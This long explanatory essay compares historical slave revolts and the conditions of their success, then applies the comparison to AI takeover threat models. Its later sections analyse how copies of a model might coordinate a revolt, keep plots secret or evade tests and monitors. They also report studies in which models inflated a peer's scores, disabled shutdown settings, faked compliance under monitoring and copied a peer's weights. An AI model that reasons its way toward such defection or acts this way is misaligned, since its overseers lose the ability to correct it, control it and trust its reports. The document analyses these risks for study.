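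Historians still disagree about who deserves the credit for emancipation. James McPherson has emphasised Lincoln and the army, while Ira Berlin emphasised the slaves who forced reluctant commanders to address it. Both were probably necessary. Few slaves in the Deep South could escape before an army arrived, and generals would have had less reason to free people who kept working for the enemy.

It also mattered that the side recruiting the slaves won. Britain took in runaway slaves during the American Revolutionary War but lost. In 1865 the Union could impose its terms on the whole South, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery that December. If the North had accepted a compromise peace in 1862, many of the people in its camps might have gone back to their owners.

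### How masters divided the people they ruled

A divided ruling class can still survive if its subordinates are more divided. In Jamaica, the treaties that ended the war with the maroons helped keep the maroons and the slaves divided. The maroons promised to catch runaways and fight rebels in return for recognition of their own freedom.

Graham, in *A Descent into Hellshire*, explains that later laws turned this promise into a regular police force. The governor could call out parties of maroons, who received pay, food and a reward of forty shillings for each slave they captured. With each expedition, the planters also saw how much they needed the maroons and why they should respect the treaties. The maroons already had more freedom than most rebels could hope to win, and joining a new revolt would have put it at risk. Those still enslaved lost possible allies and found it harder to hide.

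Graham's main example is an 1819 expedition into the Hellshire Hills, a dry, rocky area a few miles from Kingston. Runaways had built huts there, grew vegetables and traded with nearby plantations for rum and gunpowder. Two armed bands, about thirty people in all, also raided farms and burned buildings. That August one of the bands killed a local official's cow, and planters convinced themselves a general revolt was coming, perhaps with help from Haiti. The governor privately thought the runaways only wanted to live like the maroons, but he still called out a hundred maroons against them.

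George Marshall, a planter and militia general, sent the maroons into the hills from several sides. His guide was a runaway called Richard. The bands had sworn an oath to support each other and violently drove Richard out when he refused to take it, which gave the authorities someone who could lead them to the bands' huts. Scipio was one of the two leaders. His sister left with Richard and helped Marshall question prisoners.

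By late September Marshall had taken in nearly 300 runaways, most of whom did not belong to the armed bands. The authorities hanged the other leader, Walker, and at least two of his men. Scipio surrendered the following year, and they hanged him too. The authorities freed Richard.

Black Jamaicans other than the maroons acted against the runaways. Slaves from the cow owner's farm burned one band's huts in revenge. But other people sided with the runaways. The authorities arrested two black soldiers for hiding some of them, and a crowd in Kingston attacked one party of maroons on its way home.

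The expedition also set the planters against each other. It cost £3,162, only about 1 percent of the colony's yearly revenue, but the Assembly objected to the bill and asked the governor to sue Marshall for almost half of it. Graham finds that spending on policing and defence rose from 1 percent of the colony's income in 1768 to 4 or 5 percent by 1834, with peaks of 6 to 8 percent during the revolts of 1795 and 1832. He suggests that these costs gradually weakened the planters' ability to resist abolition. If so, even resistance that the masters defeated could help divide them. By 1830 runaways had filled the Hellshire Hills again, and the governor's secretary asked Marshall to lead another expedition but admitted that Marshall had good reasons to refuse.

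## Which conditions separate victories from defeats when the cases are compared?

In 1760 Jamaica's masters were united, and the rebels gained nothing. In 1831 the planters were quarrelling with London, and Parliament voted for abolition some twenty months later. These two cases can't show whether elite division was decisive, because the rebels of 1831 were also far more numerous and Britain was at peace. Comparing more cases can show whether a condition is consistently present in victories and absent in defeats.

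In the table, a numerical majority means the group the rebels came from outnumbered everyone else in the territory. Working coordination means enough of them followed a common plan for long enough to use their strength. A question mark shows a doubtful entry.

| Case | Numerical majority | Working coordination | Military skill | Outside war | Elite division | Grade of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
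| Saint-Domingue, 1791–1804 | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes | Yes | State power |
| Mamluks, 1250 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | State power |
| Messenia, 370–369 BC | Yes | No? | No? | Yes | No | State power |
| Jamaican maroons, 1738–39 | No? | Yes | Yes | No? | No | Recognised autonomy |
| Jamaica, 1831–32 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Forced reform? |
| Zanj, 869–883 | No? | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes? | None? |
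| Spartacus, 73–71 BC | No | No? | Yes | Yes | No? | None |
| Jamaica, 1760–61 | Yes | No? | Yes | Yes | No | None |
| Berbice, 1763–64 | Yes | No? | No | No? | No | None |

The maroons get a "no" for numbers because they fought for their own communities while most enslaved Jamaicans stayed on the plantations. Free people probably outnumbered slaves in southern Iraq as a whole, though not in the marshes where the Zanj worked.

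Coordination is the hardest condition to assess. Saint-Domingue's former slaves fought a civil war but united against France in 1802. Messenia's helots had no known joint plan, and thousands of other helots volunteered to defend Sparta. A large contingent broke away from Spartacus. The main Jamaican rising of 1760 began about seven weeks after Tacky's revolt, when he was already dead. The Berbice rebels took most of the colony together and then fought one another.

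Some helots had served in Sparta's army, but the Thebans did most of the fighting that freed Messenia. The Zanj started as labourers and learned to fight in the battles they won. Britain made its treaties with the maroons before its war with Spain began in October 1739. The slaves in Berbice rebelled just after the Seven Years' War ended. Shortly before the Zanj revolt, the caliph's soldiers had been killing and replacing caliphs. A Roman rebel held much of Spain in Spartacus's time, but no Roman faction asked the slaves for help. The Zanj ruled territory for about fourteen years but lost all of it. Historians still dispute how far the 1831 rising hastened abolition.

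### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary if rebels never win without it, and sufficient if they always win with it. Skocpol claims that state breakdown is necessary for a social revolution, and *Analysis of necessity*, a chapter of an online textbook, takes its example from her book. A necessary condition need not be sufficient, because a state can break down without a revolution.

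Researchers can look for both kinds of condition in a table like this one by using qualitative comparative analysis, which the sociologist Charles Ragin introduced in the 1980s. They treat each case as a combination of conditions instead of estimating a separate effect for each condition. A condition may matter only alongside others, and different combinations may lead to the same result. For example, elite division could be essential to one route to victory even though it isn't enough by itself and rebels elsewhere won without it.

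The researcher lists every possible combination of conditions in a truth table. With k yes-or-no conditions there are 2^k combinations, as *The truth table* explains, so five conditions give 32. The nine cases cover only eight of them, because the Mamluks and the Zanj have the same five entries. The other 24 combinations don't appear in these cases.

If two winning combinations differ in only one condition, the researcher can next drop that condition, since rebels won both with it and without it. Saint-Domingue and the Mamluks differ only in numbers, so a majority looks unnecessary when the other four conditions are present. But the Zanj had the same combination as the Mamluks and lost. A contradiction like this usually means that a condition is missing. The obvious candidate is access, since the Bahriyya could reach the sultan with a sword and the Zanj could not. Adding access as a condition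 would remove the contradiction but double the number of possible combinations to 64.

No other two winning combinations differ in only one condition, so simplifying further requires guesses about cases nobody has seen. Saint-Domingue and Jamaica in 1831 shared a majority, coordination and elite division, but Saint-Domingue also had military skill and an outside war. To conclude that neither mattered, a researcher would have to assume that rebels with the three shared conditions would also have won with skill but no war, and with war but no skill.

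### What the victories have in common

No condition is present in every victory. Coordination comes closest, appearing in four of the five. The exception is Messenia, where a foreign army did much of the fighting. Each condition also appears in at least one defeat, so none is sufficient. Military skill and outside war were each more common in the defeats (three of four) than in the victories (three of five).

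In these nine cases, rebels won something whenever enslaved people were a majority and either coordinated or faced a divided elite. Only Saint-Domingue and Jamaica in 1831 fit that description, and both had coordination and elite division, so the comparison can't show which of the two made the difference.

Comparing the cases mechanically can also lead to false conclusions. Among the conditions compared, Messenia and Jamaica in 1760 differ only in military skill, which the losing Jamaican rebels had and the winning Messenians lacked. This doesn't show that skill hurt the Jamaicans. The outcomes differed because war brought the Messenians an ally but gave the Jamaican rebels' masters experienced troops.

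### Changing a few judgements

Brown describes the 1760 risings as a planned war, which gives some reason to change their coordination entry to "yes". With that change, a majority with coordination no longer guarantees success. Someone who shares Geggus's doubts about the 1831 rising could count it as a defeat. With that change alone, both pairs of conditions that had always led to success would include a defeat.

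One could also drop the Mamluks as too privileged to count. That change alone makes numbers look more important, because it removes the contradiction with the Zanj, who then differ from the rebels of Saint-Domingue only in lacking a majority. The table shows the result of making all three changes together.

| Condition | Victories with it, first coding | Defeats with it, first coding | Victories with it, after the changes | Defeats with it, after the changes |
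|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical majority | 3 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Working coordination | 4 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Military skill | 3 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Outside war | 3 of 5 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Elite division | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

After these changes, each of which a reasonable historian might make, every condition is about as common among the defeats as among the victories. Coordination is especially easy to misjudge, because a quarrel among rebels looks fatal only if they lost. Saint-Domingue's rebels won even though they quarrelled at least as violently as Spartacus's did.

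A narrower condition holds up better: whether a foreign state fought on the rebels' side or armed them. Spain armed the rebels in Saint-Domingue, Britain's navy later cut off the French there, and Thebes freed Messenia. None of the defeated rebels in the table had such help, and none of the three changes affects this. But patterns are easy to find once the results are known, and cases outside the table count against this one. Rebels in Grenada and St Vincent had French backing in 1795, and Britain defeated them the next year.

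### Why nine cases cannot give the odds

Five of these nine uprisings won something, but almost every other slave revolt failed. The nine are included because they are famous or instructive, which favors victories, so their success rate is much higher than that of slave revolts in general.

This choice of cases distorts every percentage drawn from them. In the first coding, five cases had working coordination and four of those won, an apparent success rate of 80 percent. Suppose instead that there were 180 uprisings, roughly the number on Geggus's list, and only five won. If a quarter of the 175 defeats had coordination, as in the table, then uprisings with coordination would have lost about 44 times and won four times, a success rate of about 8 percent.

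Chance could also produce a match this close. If someone assigned five "yes" entries at random among the nine cases, at least four would fall on the five victories one time in six. With five independent columns filled this way, at least one would match the victories this closely about 60 percent of the time.

The cases aren't independent either, because the maroon treaties affected later revolts in Jamaica. A tenth case could easily break the pattern. In Demerara in 1823, for example, slaves were an overwhelming majority and the planters were resisting London's reforms, but troops crushed the rising.

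### Campaigns from 1900 to 2006

Researchers who study modern uprisings have many more cases to compare. In a 2008 article, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Stephan and Chenoweth compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Nearly all of them aimed to remove a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a region. They counted a campaign as successful if it achieved its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the result. Of the nonviolent campaigns, 53 percent succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones.

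They also estimated the effect of large-scale defections, in which a government's soldiers or police stopped carrying out orders. Among nonviolent campaigns, defections multiplied the chance of success relative to failure by about 46. If campaigns without defections succeeded once for every four failures, campaigns with them would succeed 46 times for every four failures, or about 92 percent of the time. The estimate rests on 94 campaigns, so the exact figure means little.

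For violent campaigns, which are more like most slave revolts, the corresponding multiple was only about two and not statistically distinguishable from no effect. Open support from a foreign state nearly tripled their relative chance of success, though the result was significant only at the 10 percent level. That finding fits Saint-Domingue and Messenia. Foreign support made no detectable difference to nonviolent campaigns.

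None of this shows that defections cause victories. Stephan and Chenoweth counted defections up to the end of each campaign, so some soldiers may have changed sides because the campaign was already winning. They acknowledged that their data lacked the timing information needed to establish causes. They also expected nonviolent methods to make defections more likely, but found no significant effect.

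Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book of the same title, *Why Civil Resistance Works*, argues that nonviolent campaigns attract more people because joining them is easier and less dangerous, and that large, varied crowds can then win over a regime's supporters. In one of its main models, campaigns with twice as many participants at their peak had roughly 30 percent higher odds of success. The same number of participants counted for less in a more populous country, which suggests that the share of the population mattered.

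A popular version of this finding is the "3.5% rule", the claim that no government survives when 3.5 percent of the population mobilises against it at once. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calls it a tendency and not a law. Bahrain's 2011–14 movement failed although more than 6 percent of the population took part at its peak, and most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5 percent.

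### Critics and the recent decline

The data probably leave out many failures. Historians may never record a nonviolent movement that the police break up in its first week, just as many slave plots left no record. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak, 2023) describes an earlier search in which Fabrice Lehoucq found 13 missing campaigns in South America. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those had succeeded. Chenoweth replied that Lehoucq may have used different criteria for including cases.

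Dworschak then reran the book's eight main models. In three of them, the advantage of nonviolence was not statistically significant. The book had printed marks of significance beside it, but according to a footnote, these referred to nonviolence and participation taken together. He also added imaginary failed campaigns, modelled on real ones, to the most thorough model that still showed an effect. Adding one was usually enough to make the result insignificant even at the loose 10 percent level. When he left participation out of the model, the result survived the addition of more failures but was still vulnerable to factors the model omitted.

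Anisin (2020), in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance*, added nineteenth-century cases and others that earlier lists had missed, and put the success rate of nonviolent campaigns at 48 percent. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, find that Chenoweth and Stephan's book misreported some results, and that the data give no clear basis for saying that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective than violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan issued corrected tables in April 2026. Chenoweth's *Data Projects* page also lists their August 2026 working paper, "Evidence for the Effectiveness of Nonviolent Resistance is Surprisingly Strong".

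These critics mostly dispute the gap between nonviolent and violent campaigns, which matters little for slave revolts. The estimates for foreign support and defections have received less attention, but they come from the same incomplete list.

Success has also become rarer. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the data to 2019 and found that fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded since 2010, compared with 8 percent of violent ones. Average peak participation in nonviolent campaigns had fallen from 2.7 percent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 percent. Chenoweth attributes the decline more to this drop, and to movements relying on marches instead of strikes, than to governments getting better at repression. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab reports that mass movements demanding democracy have lost in about 90 percent of cases since 2010,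 but it covers a narrower group of movements, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If the success rate can fall this far within a few decades, a twentieth-century average is a poor estimate for an uprising in 1763 or 1831.

### Why citizens are an imperfect guide to slaves

Few slave revolts would have qualified for the 2008 data, because most of its violent campaigns come from a list of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. The fighting in Jamaica in 1760–61, one of the largest slave revolts in the British Caribbean, killed about 460 people. Most of the violent campaigns in the data had therefore already become wars.

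Citizens also have protections that slaves lacked. A protester can usually go home afterwards, and no employer can legally sell her or her children. Soldiers may hesitate to shoot at a crowd that could include their relatives, whereas slaves more often faced militiamen who owned slaves or managed them for a living. Even among modern movements, nonviolent campaigns succeeded less often when they came from minority ethnic groups or groups excluded from power, according to research by Devorah Manekin and Tamar Mitts that Borbáth and Dollbaum cite.

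The Jamaican strike of 1831 is the closest of the nine cases to a modern civil campaign. An estimated 18,000 to 60,000 people took part, roughly 5 to 16 percent of the island's population, which is above 3.5 percent. Even so, no regiment changed sides, whereas many of the soldiers who deserted Leclerc in Saint-Domingue were former slaves.

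## Would AI systems find it easier than enslaved people to act together?

Enslaved people found it hard to act together because they doubted one another and informers could betray them. Many people who worry about AI takeover think AI systems could avoid most of these difficulties, because millions of them can be copies of one another.

### The threat model, step by step

A company trains a model by setting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The company then runs many copies of the model, called instances, each with its own instructions and task. Because their work is profitable, instances spread through firms, laboratories, government offices and perhaps armies.

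Suppose training has also given the model aims its makers didn't intend. As long as people can easily shut the instances down, behaving well serves those aims best. At some point, enough instances turn on their operators together, get control of computers that people can't switch off, and use those computers to gain more power.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out a version of this in 2022. He compared the waiting period to the run-up to a civil war, when rebels avoid isolated, hopeless attacks until they see a chance to band together. The AI systems in his scenario would also need a refuge, as the maroons did. They might get one by recruiting people to rent servers for them, or by faking ordinary work on a company's machines.

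### How many copies could there be?

Karnofsky wanted to show that AI systems no cleverer than people could win by numbers. He assumed that training the first system able to do nearly everything a remote worker does would take 10^30 operations, and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations per second. The hardware used for training could then supply

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds of work,

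or about 300 million years. That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year each, about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. If the training had taken only three months, the same hardware could run more than a billion copies at once. One objection was that a developer might have spent all its money on training. The reply was that anyone who could raise that much for a speculative project could raise it again once the project had worked.

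This calculation is now mostly of historical interest, because Karnofsky wrote it before ChatGPT's release and was guessing about a model in 2036. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* gives a newer estimate, based on the roughly 19 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced each day in 2025. A person thinking in words for eight hours uses roughly 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5's output would match that of about 80 million people. But on software tasks that take a skilled person an hour, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods gives about 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate covers only the tasks that GPT-5 could do.

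By the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, a widely used AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. The earlier estimate assumed 1.1 million, so the same method would now give about 11 million workers.

Worldwide capacity is much larger. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that Nvidia's Blackwell chips could have produced between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second at the end of 2025 if they had all run the same large open model. That would support between 14 million and 570 million instances at once, each producing 35 tokens a second. The low figure is for requests with very long inputs, which are common when AI systems work as agents. Capacity is growing by a factor of about 3.4 a year, so the low figure would be close to 50 million instances by the end of 2026.

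Counting copies also leaves out their speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies at fifty times human thinking speed, using 6 percent of its hardware. They would do as much thinking as fifty million copies at human speed, but a plot among the faster million would have far fewer members and could take much less time.

Karnofsky's figure of hundreds of millions of AI systems no longer looks far-fetched, but large numbers don't ensure coordination. The Berbice rebels outnumbered the Dutch fourteen to one and lost after turning on each other. Karnofsky avoided this difficulty by asking readers to assume that the AI systems would coordinate. In a footnote, he said only that they had many ways to do so, such as emailing each other.

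### Defecting without a plot

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how AI systems might turn on people in large numbers without exchanging messages. He argued that training keeps whatever behaviour scores well. A system that sought influence for its own ends would also score well, because good work would win it more responsibility. Testing for trustworthiness might only favour the systems best at seeming trustworthy.

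People might come to depend on AI systems so heavily that they couldn't recover from what Christiano called a "correlated automation failure", in which many systems fail together. Each system might then gain more from the aftermath of a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate. He expected cooperation to break down during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would go wrong and make the emergency worse, pushing others into conditions unlike their training, where they would fail too.

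This account combines two processes. Some systems merely malfunction, as several bridges might collapse in the same flood. Others have aims of their own and act because their odds have improved. Only the second is correlated defection, in which many instances defect alike, without exchanging messages, because they share weights and training. The nearest equivalent under slavery was a rumour of emancipation, but a rumour had to spread, whereas copies would already have the same tendency to respond.

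In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI "employees". He said that by then the AI systems would be much more powerful than people, and that almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose undoing the change.

One reader of Christiano's essay objected that the most influential systems would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they would police each other. The world's leaders could all launch coups on the same day, but that doesn't make it likely. Another reader pointed to China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without much coordination. The first reader thought it would be difficult for systems as powerful as today's companies to combine against the rest, but fairly easy for systems as powerful as countries. The history of Jamaica's maroons supports the original objection, since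 they had land and treaties to lose and helped hunt rebels.

### Free riding and the fear of going first

Copies of a model would have no incentive to free ride if they cared only about some result in the world and not about their own survival. Suppose every copy gains B if they succeed and loses L if they fail, because people would then retrain the model to remove the aim the copies share.

If the revolt succeeds with probability P, a copy that joins can expect PB − (1 − P)L. If its absence lowers the chance of success by c, a copy that stays out can expect (P − c)B − (1 − P + c)L. Joining is better by

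c(B + L),

which is positive if the copy makes any difference at all. The first copy to act wouldn't need extra courage either, because people could delete it without removing the aim from the others.

The copies would still have to judge whether a revolt was worth attempting. If carrying on as before is worth S to them, they should revolt only if

P > (S + L) / (B + L).

With B and L at 10 and S at 1, the copies need a 55 percent chance of success to revolt. If they all think their chances are lower, they all wait. Shared aims could therefore keep every copy obedient for as long as people kept the chance of success below that level.

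Copies with the same weights might still want different outcomes, just as two clones of a selfish man would each want money for himself. If training made each instance care about its own reward or survival, free riding would return, because one instance among a million would make very little difference to the outcome.

Being identical could also stop AI systems from starting a revolt. Granovetter's hypothetical crowd of 100 rioted because its members had different thresholds (the number of others who had to be rioting before they would join), so each person who joined brought in the next. If all 100 had been copies with a threshold of 1, each would have waited for someone else to start, and nobody would have rioted. If their threshold had been 0, they would all have rioted at once.

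On slave ships, larger groups of captives revolted less often. With AI, a developer that doubles the number of instances of a model also doubles the number with the same tendencies, and nobody has to recruit them. If those tendencies include a willingness to defect, coordination could increase with the number of instances.

### Can copies predict one another?

Each of Leeson's doubtful sailors had to guess whether the other would rebel, but a copy of an AI system could estimate what another copy would do from what it would do itself.

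Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with thirteen language models in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*. They instructed each instance to maximise its own reward and told it that the other player was running the same model. Both instances chose once, without communicating. A score of 0 matched the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, a result in which neither player could gain by changing only its own choice. A score of 1 matched the best joint result.

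The games included versions of the captives' two main problems. In a stag hunt, both players do best by cooperating, but cooperating is risky if the other player holds back, as it was for the two sailors. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by free riding, which means letting the other cooperate alone. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash got the best joint result in five of the seven types of game. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four types, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, including the prisoner's dilemma. Identifying the other player as a copy reduced GPT-5.6 Luna's free riding but did not end it.

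The smaller open models had the most trouble when the two players needed to choose different actions. Several scored below −0.5, where −1 was the worst possible result, because both instances tended to make the same choice. This matters because a revolt needs people in different roles, with some seizing the armoury while others hold the road.

Playing in groups was also harder for the models. In games between teams of two or three, most of the open models scored below the benchmark in several types of game, and nearly all did when there were three actions to choose from. They did better in games where a reward depended on enough members of each team acting, the type most like an uprising. Sinishaw and colleagues left the two strongest models out of the team games because of the cost, so it is unclear whether those two would also have trouble in larger groups.

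Copies would also have to settle on a time to act without discussing it. Caribbean slaves repeatedly planned risings for Christmas, a date that everyone knew. Game theorists call an option that stands out like this a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more than twenty models, given questions with several possible answers, could pick the same one without communicating. The models often did as well as people or better, and models from the same family agreed more often. The models did worse when the natural choice depended on local culture.

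More reasoning did not help. One model often wrote an elaborate justification and then picked whichever answer came first in a shuffled list. Copies with this habit would agree if they all saw the same list in the same order. But instances working on different tasks usually see different things, so the habit could just as easily lead them to different answers.

### Would AI systems take each other's side?

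The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI systems would unite. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he expects many competing suppliers to offer systems of similar ability that improve gradually. He argues that people mostly harm each other through relationships such as employer and worker, and that competition limits this harm because a worker can find another employer. Powerful AI systems would likewise face AI rivals, and people would have AI advisers.

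If a taxi firm's scheduling system stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. Hanson considers coups by managers and generals an old problem that existing methods usually handle. He finds it implausible that all advanced AI systems would merge into one.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later helped write AI 2027, answered him in a 2022 discussion, *Linkpost Robin Hanson why not wait on AI risk*. He wrote that European powers fought each other constantly yet still divided much of the world between them. Some AI systems might at first ally with people against another AI system, he argued, but people would become less and less useful as allies, and eventually a coalition would leave them out.

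Kokotajlo also compared people to horses, which lost out to humans partly because they were bad at coordinating. Hanson replied that horses had not built humans or brought them into a horse society where each human served a particular horse. He could believe that AI systems would become powerful, but not that they would naturally unite against people.

Kokotajlo then imagined an island, Atlantis, whose people hire European workers from 1500 but ban themselves from learning how European technology works. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run the economy. Kokotajlo thought the islanders would be foolish to expect to stay in charge, even though the Europeans had arrived as servants and traders.

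He gave four reasons to expect AI systems to coordinate better than people. Human coordination is far from perfect, so AI systems could do better. They might use methods that people can't, such as reading each other's source code. Coordination has tended to improve over history. And people have already carried out coups and uprisings, so somewhat more capable conspirators should be able to as well. He thought developers might be able to train AI systems to be bad at coordinating with each other, but he didn't expect this to happen by default.

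Nearly all slave revolts failed, which weakens the argument from past uprisings. The colonial comparison also overlooks that European powers had their own governments and armies, which could make and enforce agreements. Subordinated groups often helped the masters against each other, and models from different developers might have just as little reason to unite.

No single developer uses most of the hardware either. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the five leading developers together probably used less than half. If one developer's model defected, most of the world's AI hardware would not be running it.

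This is much less reassuring if the other models have the same flaws. Dung and Mai (2025) point out that combining safety techniques helps only to the extent that they fail under different conditions. Suppose three monitoring systems each miss one plot in ten. If their failures are independent, all three miss the same plot one time in a thousand. If they always fail together, all three miss one plot in ten, so two of them add nothing. Hanson's taxi firm would have a similar problem if its replacement came from a rival that used the same training methods.

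AI systems that could act together might still prefer to bargain. In a discussion of Joe Carlsmith's essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the researcher Matthew Barnett compared taking over the world with getting rich through trade, compromise and law. He argued that even an easy takeover could be a bad choice if the lawful option were nearly as good. He noted that almost nobody fully shares his values, yet nobody has violently disempowered him.

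A good bargain raises S, the value of carrying on as before. If S is 8 instead of 1 in the earlier example, the copies need a 90 percent chance of success before revolt is worthwhile. But one reply was that AI systems might share so few values with people that any peaceful arrangement would be worth almost nothing to them. Another was that they could take power lawfully, through persuasion or lobbying. People would also have to let AI systems keep what a bargain gave them. The maroons had land under their treaties, whereas the law usually let masters take back anything a slave had.

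### What owners can do to a model

Slaveholders had no reliable way to find out what enslaved people were thinking. Masters on St. Croix had thought well of several men who later led the uprising there. An AI developer, by contrast, can put the same model into thousands of invented situations, including fake chances to revolt, and study how it responds. If each test has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing a hidden aim, 3,000 independent tests together have a 95 percent chance of exposing it.

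The developer can also examine the model's internal workings, retrain it and replace every instance. Virginia could hang Gabriel, but his death didn't change what other enslaved people wanted. Because instances share weights, catching one misbehaving can expose a flaw in all of them.

Instances also lack some advantages that captives had. Each usually has its own context (the text and data it is working with) and may have no memory of other tasks. Captives on a slave ship spent weeks together and could learn whom to trust. An instance that answers one customer's question may run for only a few seconds and have no way to tell how many others are ready to act.

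Copying could also help the rebels. An escaped slave was one free person, but an AI instance that copied its weights to an outside server could run as many copies as it could find hardware for. Owners may also hesitate to use their powers. The captain of the *Robert* spared Tomba because Tomba would sell for a high price, and a company whose customers depend on a model has a similar reason not to withdraw it. Retraining might also leave a model's aim in place and teach the model to hide it, as Christiano feared.

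### Betrayal among copies

The basic betrayal calculation treats each plotter's decision as independent, but copies of a model would not decide independently. Let w be the probability that all n plotters respond alike, so that either every one of them informs or none does. Otherwise they decide separately, and each has a probability p of informing in either case. The chance of at least one informer is

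wp + (1 − w)[1 − (1 − p)^n].

The table uses p = 2 percent.

| Number of plotters | Independent people (w = 0) | Similar copies (w = 0.9) | Identical responses (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 4% | 2% |
| 200 | 98% | 12% | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost certain | 12% | 2% |

If copies respond identically, adding more of them doesn't make betrayal more likely. There is a 98 percent chance that none would inform and a 2 percent chance that all would, in which case the developer could uncover the plot by questioning any one of them. Among 200 people who each had an independent 2 percent chance of informing, a few would usually inform, and the chance that all would is practically zero. Shared weights therefore make both total secrecy and total exposure more likely.

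Real instances wouldn't respond identically, because they get different instructions and models usually choose their words partly at random. Even tiny differences matter in a very large plot. A million instances would have at least an even chance of keeping a secret only if each one's independent chance of revealing it were no more than about one in 1.4 million, compared with about one in 290 for 200 people.

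Correlated defection avoids this limit because instances that have never exchanged messages have no plan to reveal. The developer would have to find the shared tendency by testing the model before it acted. But the 95 percent chance of finding it in 3,000 tests holds only if the tests are independent. If the model can distinguish tests from real work, all 3,000 could miss the tendency for the same reason.

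## What have AI agents been seen to do together?

In 2026 researchers tested whether AI systems are willing to protect one another from shutdown. Such willingness matters to anyone who uses AI systems to watch other AI systems.

### Saving another model from shutdown

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight models from American and Chinese developers, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Each model worked as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a file store. It worked for a fictional company on a routine job that would decide whether a second agent survived. Records showed the model how well the two had cooperated in the past. In the main version, a memory file described 47 rounds of trust games and gave the other agent a score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

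There were six scenarios. In one, the model graded the other agent's finances, and an honest grade meant that agent would be shut down. In another, it marked twenty of the other agent's answers, which were too poor to pass. One variant let the model change the setting that controlled shutdown, and another compared how it behaved when the company said it was watching with how it behaved when nobody was. In the last two, the model cleared files from a server that was about to close. The other agent's weights were among the files, and the instructions gave no reason to save them.

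All eight models sometimes acted to save the other agent. They raised its scores, switched off the shutdown setting, pretended to comply when they expected monitoring, or copied its weights to another server. The rates reached 99 percent for cooperative peers. Models also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative, though less often. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt did not mention protecting a peer (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026).

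Some models may be generous markers, so the researchers subtracted the rate at which each model inflated scores when the company's policy didn't mention shutdown. If a model inflated scores in 70 percent of runs with the threat and 20 percent without it, the reported rate would be 50 percent.

An independent replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, found the same pattern in most scenarios across five of the models. Its rates for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When Potter's group reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same setup, their results also differed from their original ones, perhaps because Google had changed something. The tendency seems real, but the 99 percent figure is weak evidence of how often a current model would do this.

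To test whether this was solidarity among AI systems, the replication replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, it found no significant difference between how much they protected the human and the AI. The models may have been generally reluctant to harm a colleague. Duke University's *I'm Sorry Hal, I Can't Say That* (2026) similarly suggests that models may have absorbed human ideas of loyalty from their training text, or may be extending their safety training to cover harm to software. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), from the institute behind the original study, describes "peer-preservation" as a label for behaviour and makes no claim about genuine intent.

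A later study by the same group, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, made models choose whether to save the other agent's weights or a human partner's files, because the second server had room for only one. In some runs, models moved company files to make room for both. This also looks more like general protectiveness than siding with AI against people.

In the replication, Kimi K2.5's written reasoning acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and offered a justification in 99 percent of the cases where it misbehaved, according to another model that classified the transcripts. The Claude models sometimes refused the task openly and called the shutdown unethical, so neither Kimi nor Claude was simply confused about its instructions. Among five sizes of Qwen3.5, the smaller models tended to protect peers more than the larger ones, so the behaviour doesn't simply increase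 with ability.

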